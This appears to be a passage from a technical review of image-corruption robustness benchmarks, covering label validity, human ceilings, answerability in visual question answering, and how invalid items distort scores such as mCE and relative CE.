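More complete labels would make vanished objects a bigger problem for corruption benchmarks. The researchers count 16,219 missing boxes in COCO, but only 2,685 of them are for objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to most annotators. Many of the rest are probably objects that blur would erase first. Even on unaltered COCO pictures, Grounding DINO scored 38.4 on small objects and 78.8 on large ones, measured by a version of AP that accounts for the annotators' uncertainty. Anyone who corrupts the newly labelled pictures should therefore report results by object size, or at least check which small objects remain visible.

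### Fog and distance

Small objects in street scenes are usually far away, so fog affects them most. Foggy Cityscapes adds synthetic fog whose effect grows with distance, using the exponential formula described for Kar and colleagues' benchmark. At the highest fog density, an object keeps exp(−0.02 × 20), or 67%, of its contrast at 20 metres and 1.8% at 200 metres.

If the nearby pedestrian in the earlier example stands 20 metres away, the one who looks a tenth as tall is at 200 metres. A difference of 40 brightness steps shrinks to 27 for the nearby pedestrian and to less than one for the distant one. Rounding removes most of the distant pedestrian's remaining difference, but the bounding box stays in the label file.

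Michaelis and colleagues found that their detector's AP fell from 36.4 on clear images to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog thickened. Training with restyled images raised AP in the thickest fog to 26.2, so the ordinary detector had missed many objects that were still detectable.

They also tested a detector on real weather in BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. Trained on clear-weather pictures, it scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The rain result is weak evidence of robustness because many of the "rainy" pictures show only wet roads.

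### What ACDC's annotators could not identify

Real bad weather raises a different labelling problem, because there is no clean original from which to copy a mask. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, solved this by driving the same Swiss routes in bad and good conditions. They matched the recordings by GPS and selected 4,006 pictures, split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Annotators labelled each picture in two stages:

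1. They saw only the bad-weather picture and left blank any pixel whose class they couldn't determine beyond question.
2. They then saw the matching clear-weather picture and the original video, and used these to fill in blanks and correct mistakes.

A clear picture of the same place taken on another day can reveal a kerb under snow, but it won't show a pedestrian who was there only when the foggy image was taken. A video frame from a moment later may show the pedestrian more clearly.

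Invalid regions are the pixels whose label changed between the stages, and they make up 7.5% of all pixels. Another 7.5% stayed unclear even with the extra material, and the benchmark excludes them. The remaining 85% kept the label that annotators had given them from the bad-weather image alone.

Ordinary IoU on ACDC includes the invalid regions, so it tests models on some pixels that people could not identify. ACDC therefore adds a second score that also uses the model's confidence at each pixel. If the confidence is below a chosen threshold, the pixel counts as "cannot tell", which earns credit in an invalid region and loses credit elsewhere. The final score is an average over many thresholds.

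The table compares three results for DeepLabv3+. For the last column, the network trained in that condition received the true map of invalid regions as its confidence.

| Condition | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained in that condition | Same network, with the invalid regions known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 73.1 |
| Night | 25.0 | 59.2 | 67.1 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 70.5 | 72.0 |

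Training on real bad weather raised the scores by 23 to 34 points, so the pictures contain far more usable information than the Cityscapes-trained network extracted. Giving the network the locations where people had failed added another 8 points at night but only 1.5 in rain or snow. When Sakaridis and colleagues instead used the network's own confidence to decide where to abstain, the score of a version trained on all four conditions fell from 70.0 to 67.8.

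Scores for small objects were lowest in fog. The networks trained on each condition scored 53.5 on people in fog, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow, while roads scored above 91 in all three. The paper suggests that distant people have both low contrast and low resolution. Some of the difference could also come from the scenes, because each condition has its own set of pictures.

Synthetic and real weather differ in how hard each condition is for a segmentation network. In Kamann and Rother's test, a Cityscapes-trained DeepLabv3+ scored 64.1 in synthetic fog and 18.8 in synthetic snow. On ACDC, the same type of network scored 45.7 in real fog and 42.0 in real snow. The street scenes differ, and the network versions may too, but the gap between synthetic and real snow is large. ImageNet-C's snow puts flakes and a white haze over the picture, whereas real snow also covers the ground and makes roads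 look like pavements. An annotator may need the clear-weather picture to find the kerb in real snow, a difficulty that synthetic flakes do not reproduce.

Newer datasets give annotators more evidence. MUSES, by Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, pairs 2,500 labelled driving images with recordings from non-camera sensors, which can help identify objects that are barely visible in the images.

A synthetic benchmark copies its masks from the clear picture, so it has the equivalent of ACDC's second-stage labels but skips the first stage. The labels may be right about the scene, but they don't record which pixels a person could still identify in the corrupted picture. Annotators could supply that information by labelling the corrupted pictures without seeing the originals. At ACDC's average of 3.3 hours per picture for both stages, labelling all 37,500 corrupted versions of the 500 Cityscapes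 validation pictures would take about 124,000 hours. Labelling five pictures for each of the 75 combinations would take about 1,240 hours and would show roughly where small objects and boundaries disappear.

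## Visual questions whose answers disappear

Visual question answering tests a model with a picture and a question about it, such as "Is there a bus?" Builders of robustness benchmarks corrupt the picture and usually keep the question and the recorded answer. The same blur can make one question about a picture impossible to answer while another can still be answered, so whether an item is valid depends on the question as well as the picture.

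### Four questions about one street photograph

Suppose a photograph 640 pixels wide shows a red bus 240 pixels long and 60 high. People wait beside it in a line, 12 pixels apart. The route number is 6 pixels tall, and the strokes of its digits are 2 or 3 pixels apart. Defocus blur erases a row of evenly spaced details once the blur disk is about 1.2 times as wide as their spacing. The digits therefore disappear when the disk is 3 or 4 pixels wide, and the people merge when it is about 15 pixels wide. The table applies this rule to three of ImageNet-C's blur settings.

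| Question | Disk 7 pixels wide (level 1) | 13 pixels (level 3) | 21 pixels (level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the route number? | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| How many people are waiting? | Survives | Doubtful | Lost |
| Is there a bus? | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| What colour is it? | Survives | Survives | Survives |

With a disk 60 pixels wide, the bus becomes a red smear that could also be a van or a shopfront. A viewer can no longer answer "Is there a bus?" but can still answer "What colour is it?", having learned from the second question that there is a bus. Other corruptions erase the answers in a different order. Converting the photograph to greyscale, for example, removes the colour but leaves the other three answers.

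### Photographs from people who could not check them

Blind people who used the phone app VizWiz took a picture, recorded a spoken question about it and waited for a sighted person to answer. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) released 31,173 of these questions and collected ten new answers to each from crowd workers. They told workers to answer "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, for example all black or too blurry, and "unanswerable" if the picture did not contain the answer. For 28.6% of the questions, at least half the answers were one of these two.

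Chiu, Zhao and Gurari studied the pictures separately from the questions in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020). For each of 39,181 VizWiz pictures, they asked five workers to describe the content in a sentence, or to click a button if poor quality made it unrecognisable. Workers could zoom in and rotate the picture, and they ticked any flaws in it. A label counted if at least two of the five chose it, so a picture could count as both blurred and free of flaws.

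By this rule, 14.8% of the pictures were unrecognisable. The rate varied widely by flaw. (The figures for framing and blur in the last column follow from the published rates by Bayes' theorem.)

| Flaw | Share of all pictures | Unrecognisable among them |
|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 55.6% | 19% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 26% |
| Needs rotating | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
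| Something in the way | 3.6% | just over 40% |
| No flaws | 48.4% | 3.9% |

When the picture was unrecognisable, the share of unanswerable questions rose from 28.7% to 58.7%. At these rates, 1,000 typical questions would divide as follows:

| | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable picture | 652 | 200 |
| Unrecognisable picture | 61 | 87 |

Discarding every unrecognisable picture would remove 61 valid questions and leave 200 of the 287 unanswerable ones. Many of those 200 are probably about something the picture doesn't show, such as an expiry date on the other side of a carton.

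The 61 answerable questions may include some about colour or light, which need little detail, but some probably result from the different cutoffs. A picture could count as "unrecognisable" if two of five workers judged it so, even if the other three described it without trouble, whereas a question counted as unanswerable only if half of its ten answers marked it that way.

The wording of a question also helps to predict whether it has an answer. When Gurari and colleagues trained models to pick out unanswerable questions, average precision was 64% with the picture alone and 71.7% with the picture and question together. Automatic measures of picture quality are a poor substitute for these models. Chiu and colleagues tested five measures that don't need a clean original for comparison, and the scores of recognisable and unrecognisable pictures overlapped heavily.

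### ImageNet classes in the same photographs

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) uses VizWiz photographs to test ordinary image classifiers. The dataset has 8,900 pictures and covers 200 ImageNet classes. A picture was included only if at least two of its five captions named a candidate class. Three workers then marked which of ten suggested categories they could see, and a class was kept if at least two of them marked it. More than a third of the pictures have several labels, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them.

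The researchers took their quality labels from the earlier study, using the same rule of two workers out of five. These labels cover 7,147 of the pictures. Of these, 3,949 count as clean and 5,193 as corrupted, so at least 1,995 count as both. This overlap probably makes the measured effect of poor quality too small.

Even so, the 100 models tested were on average 10.3 percentage points less accurate on the corrupted group. ResNet-50 scored 47.7% on clean pictures and 37.1% on corrupted ones. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain much of this drop, because several people had named the object from the corrupted picture itself. But this requirement also excludes most pictures near the limit of recognition, so the set is of little use for finding the point at which corruption makes a label invalid.

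### Corrupted pictures with unchanged answers

*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) applied 14 corruptions at five levels to 3,000 photographs with about 16,000 questions. Most of the corruptions resemble those in ImageNet-C. The accuracy of LLaVA-13B, the best of the six models, fell from 79.8% on clean pictures to an average of 72.5% on corrupted ones. Shot noise removed an average of 23.6% of the models' original accuracy, and the brightness change removed 6.6%.

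The researchers kept the original answers and do not report checking whether people could still answer the questions. They also average over all questions, so the score falls by the same amount whether the corruption made a route number unreadable or the model missed a bus that was still visible.

*R-Bench*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), covers 33 kinds of corruption that can occur between taking a photograph and giving it to a model. It has 2,970 human-labeled question-answer pairs, but a viewer may not be able to find the correct answer in the corrupted picture. *Robust-R1* (2025) reports *R-Bench* results at three corruption strengths. From the lowest to the highest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score fell from 0.64 to 0.57 on multiple-choice questions but stayed at 0.49 on open ones. The open-question score may have stayed the same because those questions ask about things that survive the corruption,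 or because the model answers many of them without using the picture.

Newer benchmarks separate results by type of question, which makes lost answers easier to find. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tests 34 abilities under 40 corruptions. *CLEAR* (2026) applies 16 corruptions at three strengths to images from six existing benchmarks, so each corrupted picture has a clean counterpart.

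*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) gives the most detailed results. It applied 42 corruptions at three strengths each and seven on-off changes, such as flipping the picture, for 133 settings in all. It tested 11 open models on 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require specialist knowledge. The table gives the average drop on MMBench for the nine models in the main comparison.

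| Change | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Glass blur, lowest strength | 8.1 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |

The researchers conclude that these models understand content well but are spatially fragile. The glass blur results support this. The drop was larger at the lowest strength than at the highest (7.0 points against 4.1 for the Qwen models), even though a stronger blur should erase at least as many answers as a weaker one. At least part of the drop at the lowest strength must therefore come from the models rather than from erased answers.

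The flips and inverted colours are weaker evidence. Saxena and colleagues call these changes trivial and keep the recorded answers, but inverting the colours turns a red bus cyan, so "red" is no longer the right answer. A left-right flip changes the answer to "Which side of the road is the bus on?" Saxena and colleagues report no human check of how many of the 869 questions this affects.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) test 13 models with 19 corruptions at five levels, keeping examples on which corruption changes the models' predictions. Selecting examples this way makes the test more sensitive, but it may also favour questions whose answers have disappeared, since a good model should change its prediction on those. They also found that mild corruption can raise accuracy through unstable changes from wrong answers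 to right ones, so a higher score does not always mean that a model perceives the image better.

### Text, documents and charts

Text is easy to erase because the difference between two answers may be a few pixels, such as the two small openings that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Reducing the resolution has much the same effect as blur. People can still tell digits apart on a grid 3 pixels wide and 5 high, but hardly on a smaller one, so a digit 20 pixels tall stays legible at a quarter of its size but not at an eighth. *Res-Bench* (2025) uses the same 1,200 questions, 200 of them about reading text, at 12 resolutions. It could show at which resolution such answers disappear if people also tried to read the text at each one.

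Printed text tolerates a loss of contrast better because black letters on white paper start with the largest possible difference in brightness. Even ImageNet-C's strongest contrast setting leaves the letters distinct from the paper in the stored file.

How much blur it takes to make a question about a document unanswerable also depends on how predictable the missing text is. A reader who can make out "Th_nk y_u" knows the missing letters, but a missing digit in a phone number can't be worked out from the others. A receipt is in between. If the prices are legible, a reader can work out a blurred total from them, so a question about the total can still be answered.

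Corrupting a chart can make some questions unanswerable while leaving others answerable. Suppose a bar chart has a small scale at the side and a coloured legend. Moderate blur makes the scale unreadable but preserves the relative heights of the bars, so a reader can still answer "Which bar is tallest?" but not "What was the value in 2019?" Converting the chart to greyscale leaves the scale readable, but the reader may no longer be able to match two bars of similar brightness to the legend. Averaging results over all chart questions would hide both effects.

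Restoring a corrupted picture cannot recover text that the corruption has erased. *Robust-U1* (2026) trains a model to recover a clean version of a corrupted picture and then answer from both. This may make faint evidence easier to use, but if blur and rounding have made a 3 and an 8 identical, the model can only guess which digit to show in the recovered picture.

### Answering without seeing the picture

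A model can often give the recorded answer without the image. It can answer "yellow" when asked the color of a banana because bananas in photographs are usually yellow, and the wording of multiple-choice options can make one of them more plausible. Researchers call such expectations language priors and measure their effect with a blank-image control, in which the model gets the same question with a blank image or no image.

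Saxena and colleagues ran this control for all nine models. The models answered about 41% of the MMBench questions correctly without pictures, compared with 88% with clean pictures. On MMMU-Pro, which has ten options per question and so a 10% score for random guessing, they scored about 24% without pictures and 36% with them.

The choice of baseline therefore matters. *ChEF* (2023), an evaluation framework, scores robustness by the accuracy that remains above random guessing. If a corruption made every MMMU-Pro picture useless, accuracy would fall from 36% to the blank-image score of 24%. The models would appear to keep 14 of 26 points, or 54%, if measured from the random-guessing rate of 10%, but none if measured from the blank-image score.

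Saxena and colleagues use the blank-image score in their relative corruption error, which is

(clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture).

The relative corruption error can also measure the share of questions whose answers a corruption erases. Suppose this share is d and the other questions stay clear. Accuracy then falls by d times the gap between the model's accuracy on clear questions and on erased ones, as with lost labels in generated pictures. If the model answers the erased questions from its priors alone, this gap is the denominator of the relative corruption error, which therefore equals d.

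For the strongest enlargement of the picture, called "upsample", the average error on MMBench was 65.6%. Lost answers could explain the whole drop only if about two-thirds of the questions had lost theirs. Enlarging a picture removes nothing, so that seems unlikely, unless the program also cropped the result to its original size. A sixfold enlargement would then leave only one thirty-sixth of the picture. (The published settings list only the enlargement factor.)

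A small drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than a large one. The strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by 0.3 points, less than 1% of what they gained from seeing the pictures. Unless losses and gains cancelled out, nearly all the answers were still visible in the compressed images.

The ratio becomes unstable when a model gains little from pictures. Two corruptions gave Qwen3-VL-4B an error above 100% on MMMU-Pro, which Saxena and colleagues call "truly adversarial". But the excess over 100% amounts to about two questions out of 532, because the model's accuracy fell by 7.4 points and its gain from pictures was 7.1.

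Removing the image is a good control but a poor robustness test. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) lists complete image removal among 20 corruptions that it describes as preserving the task's meaning. But a geometry problem has the same answer without its figure only if the text gives every length and angle needed to solve it.

### How scoring treats "cannot tell"

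When the picture no longer contains the answer, "cannot tell" is usually the right response, as in classification. Most benchmarks give it no credit. Ishmam and colleagues use the standard accuracy for open questions, which compares a model's answer with those that people gave for the clean photograph:

credit = min(number of people who gave the same answer / 3, 1).

Suppose ten people counted the passengers at the bus stop in the clear photograph. Six said "4", three said "5" and one said "3". Under heavy blur, a model that guesses "5" gets full credit, one that guesses "3" gets a third, and one that answers "cannot tell" gets nothing. Multiple choice also rewards guessing over "cannot tell" if every option is a definite answer.

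Other kinds of scoring can penalise caution too. In *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024), MiniGPTv2 did poorly on one task because it tended not to caption corrupted pictures, although that may have been the best response to an unreadable picture.

VizWiz avoids this problem by collecting answers for the flawed photograph, so "unanswerable" can count as correct. Three models trained on another dataset scored 0.06 to 0.07 on the unanswerable questions. After training on VizWiz, they scored 0.77 to 0.81. But under exact matching, "the label is too blurry to read" still gets no credit because its wording differs from the recorded answer.

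Giving credit for abstaining can also inflate a score. One fine-tuned model had an overall accuracy of 0.466 on VizWiz, and about 58% of that came from unanswerable questions. It scored only 0.275 on questions that were not yes-or-no, numerical or unanswerable. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

### Asking people the same questions

The blank-image control shows what a model can answer without the picture, but not whether the corrupted picture still contains the answer. Checking that requires people who have not seen the original to try the question on the corrupted version, with "cannot tell" as an option. The table combines the two checks.

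| People can answer from the corrupted picture | Model's answer, corrupted picture | Model's answer, no picture | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Wrong | Either | The model failed |
| Yes | Right | Wrong | The model used the picture |
| Yes | Right | Right | The model may not have needed the picture |
| No | Right | Right | The model relied on language priors |
| No | Right | Wrong | The model used evidence that people missed, or guessed |
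| No | Wrong | Either | The answer may be gone, so the error is weak evidence |

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly from clean pictures. After the pictures are blurred, people can still answer 70 of the questions, and the model gets 63 of those right. It also gets 12 of the other 30 right, the same 12 that it answers correctly without a picture. Its measured accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, but its accuracy on the questions that people can still answer is 90%.

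People also have prior expectations, and may call a blurred banana yellow even when the picture is greyscale. Some participants should answer the questions without seeing the pictures, to measure how often people guess the recorded answer.

*VLM-RobustBench* tests 1,401 questions in each of 133 settings, so checking every item once would take 186,333 judgements. Sampling 50 questions per setting would reduce this to 6,650. If each judgement takes 47 seconds, the time Chiu and colleagues' workers spent on a caption, each participant would need about 87 hours to judge the sample. This sample would be large enough to find the settings in which most answers have disappeared, but not to decide which individual questions to remove.

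## How invalid items change robustness scores

A corruption benchmark counts a wrong answer on an invalid item as an ordinary error. If every model fails on such items, they all look worse and more similar than they are. If some models still match the recorded labels, for example by guessing from the background, the items can also change which model scores highest.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

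Hendrycks and Dietterich start from top-1 error, the share of images on which a model's first answer differs from the recorded label. For each corruption, they add up a model's errors at the five severity levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

corruption error (CE) = Σ model's error / Σ AlexNet's error.

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7%, so it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

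A second score measures how much a model gets worse. It subtracts the error on clean photographs at every level:

relative CE = Σ (model's error − its clean error) / Σ (AlexNet's error − its clean error).

The average over corruptions is the relative mCE. ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, so corruption raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. Results like this led Hendrycks and Dietterich to conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

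### What happens when 40% of the items carry no information

Let q be the share of invalid items. The measured error is a weighted average:

measured error = (1 − q) × error on valid items + q × error on invalid items.

Suppose 40% of the items carry no information about the class. With 1,000 classes, a blind guess is almost always wrong, so every model's error on these items is about 100%.

| Model | Error on valid items | Measured error | CE on valid items | Measured CE |
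|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52% | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 100 = 58% | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| AlexNet | 80% | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 = 88% | 1 | 1 |

The invalid items shrink the 10-point gap between A and B to 6 points. Dividing by AlexNet's errors doesn't remove the problem, because the invalid items add the same 40 points to the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Model A makes a quarter of AlexNet's errors on the valid items, but its measured CE is more than half of AlexNet's.

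Invalid items distort relative CE more. If A's clean error is 10% and AlexNet's is 40%, A's relative CE on the valid items is (20 − 10)/(80 − 40) = 0.25. Including the invalid items raises it to (52 − 10)/(88 − 40), or about 0.88.

Invalid items also penalise a model for being accurate on clean photographs, because its error can rise by more. If a corruption turned every picture black, ResNet-50 would go from 23.9% error to 100% and AlexNet from 43.5% to 100%. ResNet-50's relative CE, which is its increase in error divided by AlexNet's, would be 76.1/56.5, or 135%, even though no model could classify the pictures.

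A modest share of invalid items could change the conclusion about ResNet-50 from slightly less robust than AlexNet to somewhat more robust. Mintun and colleagues measured ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C at about 58%. Dividing by its mCE gives an average error of about 76% for AlexNet, and these two figures reproduce the published relative mCE of 105%. If 10% of the images carried no information, ResNet-50's relative mCE on the rest would be about 99%. If 20% carried none, it would be about 89%. The calculation is rough because it uses averages and assumes that the lost images were of ordinary difficulty when clean.

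### When the order of models survives

Within one corruption, invalid items that raise every model's error equally cannot change the ranking. If A and B both gain 40 points of error, A stays ahead. The effect is much like cutting the benchmark from 50,000 pictures to 30,000, which is still plenty to detect most differences.

An average over several corruptions is less safe, because some corruptions can destroy more labels than others. In this example, half the noise pictures carry no information and all the blur pictures are valid.

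| Model | Noise, valid items | Blur | Average | Noise, all items | Average with invalid items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| D | 35% | 30% | 32.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% |

Model C is better on the valid items, but D gets the better score without either model exploiting anything. The invalid noise pictures halve C's advantage on noise, while D keeps its full advantage on blur.

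### When some models can still match the label

The ranking of models can also change within a single corruption if they perform differently on the invalid items. In the first example, A's 10-point lead on the valid items lowers its measured error by 6 points relative to B's. B overtakes A if its error on the invalid items is more than 15 points lower than A's, since 0.4 × 15 = 6. If B matches the recorded label on 20% of the invalid items, its measured error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 50%, against 52% for A.

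Li and colleagues suspect that some models use the background to classify LAION-C's most heavily covered photographs correctly. Whether such photographs count as invalid items depends on the test of label preservation.

Class frequency can have the same effect. If 30% of the pictures in a test show dogs, a model that predicts "dog" for every unrecognisable image will get about 30% of them right. ImageNet's validation set largely prevents this because it has 50 photographs of every class, but a subset or a version with broader categories may not be balanced.

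A third possibility is that the model was trained on the corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to disclose any training on the benchmark's corruptions, and they supply four extra ones for tuning. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) compared *Tent*, a method that adapts a model to unlabelled test images, with a network trained on specially chosen noise. Tent's average error on ImageNet-C was 44.0%, compared with 50.2% for the noise-trained network. Tent did better on every type of corruption except noise, so a benchmark consisting only of noise would have ranked the noise-trained network first.

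Exposure to a benchmark's corruptions during training is harder to rule out for models trained on web images. Across 40 models, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.66 between ImageNet-C and LAION-C, whose distortions are rare on the web. At that correlation, the two benchmarks rank roughly one pair of models in six in opposite orders. Exposure to ImageNet-C's corruptions may explain some of these differences, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and number of classes.

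### When a model earns credit for missing a real change

A change can also turn a picture into a clear example of another class, rather than only removing the evidence for the original one. If the label stays the same, the benchmark marks a model wrong for recognizing the new class and right for predicting the old one.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this with MNIST's handwritten digits. Researchers commonly test resistance to deliberate attacks by letting an attacker change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, and they assume that the digit stays the same. At a limit of 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one network was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer for 87% of the test digits under any permitted change.

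The researchers then looked for permitted changes that turn one digit into another. Their program took a digit, found the most similar training example of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and changed the pixels to look more like that example. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people classified the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's 100 pictures and 88% of the handmade ones.

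The network with the guarantee gave the original label for 96% of the pictures the program made, so a benchmark that copied those labels would have scored it at 96%. It agreed with the people on only 63% of these pictures and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered pictures whose correct label had changed.

Copied labels could also have reversed a comparison of networks. On the program's pictures that had changed class, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five networks built to resist attacks agreed 8% to 27% of the time. (The developers of some of these had not designed them for changes this large.)

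This failure is called excessive invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had already shown that one can change the class content of almost any input, including ImageNet photographs, without changing the network's internal response. Tramèr and colleagues add that some tests permit changes larger than the smallest one that alters the true class, so a network can get a perfect score only by misclassifying the altered picture. A stricter limit would avoid this, but would also exclude larger changes that keep the class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as the classification task.

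The experiment only partly carries over to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks resisted large changes, so they had no similar ImageNet network to test. They also show that the size of a change to a photograph is a poor guide to its meaning. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple was a change of the same total size as random noise that was imperceptible.

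Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested people on such changes, measuring size as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. When changes of size 30 were designed using an attack-resistant network, people choosing among nine categories picked a different one about 90% of the time. Changes of the same size designed using an ordinary network barely affected their choices. ImageNet-C's weakest Gaussian noise has a size of about 0.08 × √150,528 = 31, so changes of about the same size can be harmless or can alter what people see.

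But both studies searched for changes that alter the class, whereas ImageNet-C's noise is random. Random noise is much more likely to make a goldfinch unrecognizable than to make it look like a pineapple. Excessive invariance is therefore a small risk for ImageNet-C and a larger one for crops, generated edits and rotated digits, where the changed image often has a clear new label.

### Papers that report only level 5

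Hendrycks and Dietterich average over all five severity levels, but much of the research on test-time adaptation (methods like Tent) reports only the highest. The Tent paper averaged over all five levels for ImageNet-C but used only the highest for the smaller CIFAR images.

Reporting only level 5 has since become a convention. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) calls it standard practice, and *Tempora* (2026) compares nine adaptation methods at that level, citing earlier papers as precedent. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes the same protocol but warns against reading the results as a measure of general ability to adapt.

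Level 5 leaves the most room for improvement, so differences between methods are easy to see, but it also makes adaptation look better than it is. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested Tent on all 75 combinations of corruption and level for the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset.

| Level | Accuracy without adaptation | Accuracy with Tent | Gain (points) |
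|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.9% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 81.3% | 89.1% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 87.6% | 12.6 |
| 4 | 67.6% | 84.8% | 17.2 |
| 5 | 56.5% | 81.4% | 24.9 |

The gain at level 5 is nearly twice the 13.3-point average. Each of the three methods tested also lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations, mostly mild brightness changes, fog, contrast and blur. Results from level 5 alone would not have shown these losses.

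The accuracies in the table also put an upper limit on how many of these pictures can be uninformative. If a share q carried no information and the model guessed among ten classes on those pictures, its accuracy could be at most (1 − q) + 0.1q. An accuracy of 81.4% therefore limits q to about 21%. So most level 5 labels on CIFAR-10 are valid by the information test, and the unadapted model's 43.5% error must come mainly from valid items. This does not show that the same is true of ImageNet-C, which requires much finer distinctions.

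*SwordBench* follows the opposite rule and excludes level 5 as too damaged, based on sample pictures and the drop in one model's accuracy. The benchmark needs images that a model can classify once the corruption's effect inside the model is cancelled, so a cautious cutoff makes sense there. It is crude as a general rule, because it removes the same fifth of the images from every corruption, whether or not people can still recognise them.

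One group of papers uses only level 5 and another leaves it out, so their results on the same benchmark have no images in common. *IMSE* (2026) partly avoids this problem. Its main table uses level 5, but it also tests a stream of images in which each corruption rises from level 1 to level 5 and then falls back.

### Why a builder might want impossible items

Li and colleagues defend including items on which people or current models do no better than chance. To trace how accuracy falls as a corruption or transformation gets stronger, an experimenter needs measurements at both ends of the curve. If the hardest level is still easy for some models, nobody can tell where those models begin to fail.

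Hard items also keep a benchmark useful as models improve. Among nine models trained on the same web images, scores on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other common robustness tests. Removing every picture that was too hard for people would have discarded some that separate the best models from one another.

This is a good reason to include such items but a weaker reason to average them into the score. Suppose a model has a 20% error on valid items at every level and gets every uninformative item wrong. If the share of uninformative items over the five levels is 0, 0, 10%, 40% and 90%, its measured errors are 20%, 20%, 28%, 52% and 92%. Plotted by level next to human results, the last two figures show where the images stop being informative. The average, 42%, makes the model look about twice as error-prone as it is on valid items.

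### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Extra cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Report each corruption and level | None, if researchers have run them all | Readers can judge where labels stop holding |
| Show human accuracy as a ceiling | 11,400 trials for LAION-C; an estimated 48,000 for ImageNet-C | People saw the pictures under fair conditions |
| Drop or down-weight items | At least 3.75 million judgements for all of ImageNet-C | Pictures that people cannot recognise should count less |
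| Accept corrected multiple labels | Little for ImageNet, where such labels exist | Objects visible in the clean photograph remain visible |
| Give credit for abstaining | New tests of models that can abstain | The penalty for a wrong answer suits the use |

Reports should routinely include every level, which adds only a few rows to an appendix. This also avoids the reversal between models C and D if readers compare them one corruption at a time. But the levels may cover the range of damage unevenly, so Shen and colleagues recommend sampling strengths from a continuous range.

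A human ceiling, the accuracy people reach at a given severity level, provides a reference point for model scores. A model score of 65% is close to human accuracy if people score 70% at that level, but far below it if they score 98%. The ceiling is not a maximum, because trained models can exceed it. It also can't be used to identify which images are invalid, because it is an average. The human-relative index HMRI expresses the comparison between model and human accuracy as a single number.

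Dropping invalid items gives the cleanest test set but takes the most labour, and the choice of pictures to inspect can introduce bias. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research group classified 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, plus the clean versions, which took 15,774 judgements for one small dataset. If a benchmark builder dropped only the invalid pictures found this way, the inspected network's errors on invalid pictures would be removed, but errors that only other networks made on such pictures would still count. The builder should therefore choose pictures for inspection without looking at any model's answers. Weighting each picture by the share of people who recognise it avoids an arbitrary cutoff but needs several judgements per picture.

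Checking a random sample takes much less work and can be enough to correct a comparison. If people find that 40% of a sample is uninformative, the formula gives Model A an error of (52 − 40)/0.6 = 20% on the valid items. This estimate is sensitive to the uninformative share: it rises to 26% if the true share is 35% and falls to 13% if it is 45%. The gap between A and B, 6/(1 − q), is more stable, ranging only from 9.2 to 10.9 points over those shares. The correction assumes that both models fail on all the uninformative items, so it cannot correct a ranking that background guessing has reversed.

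Corrected labels deal with the wrong source labels that corrupted pictures inherit, but they do nothing for a bird lost in fog.

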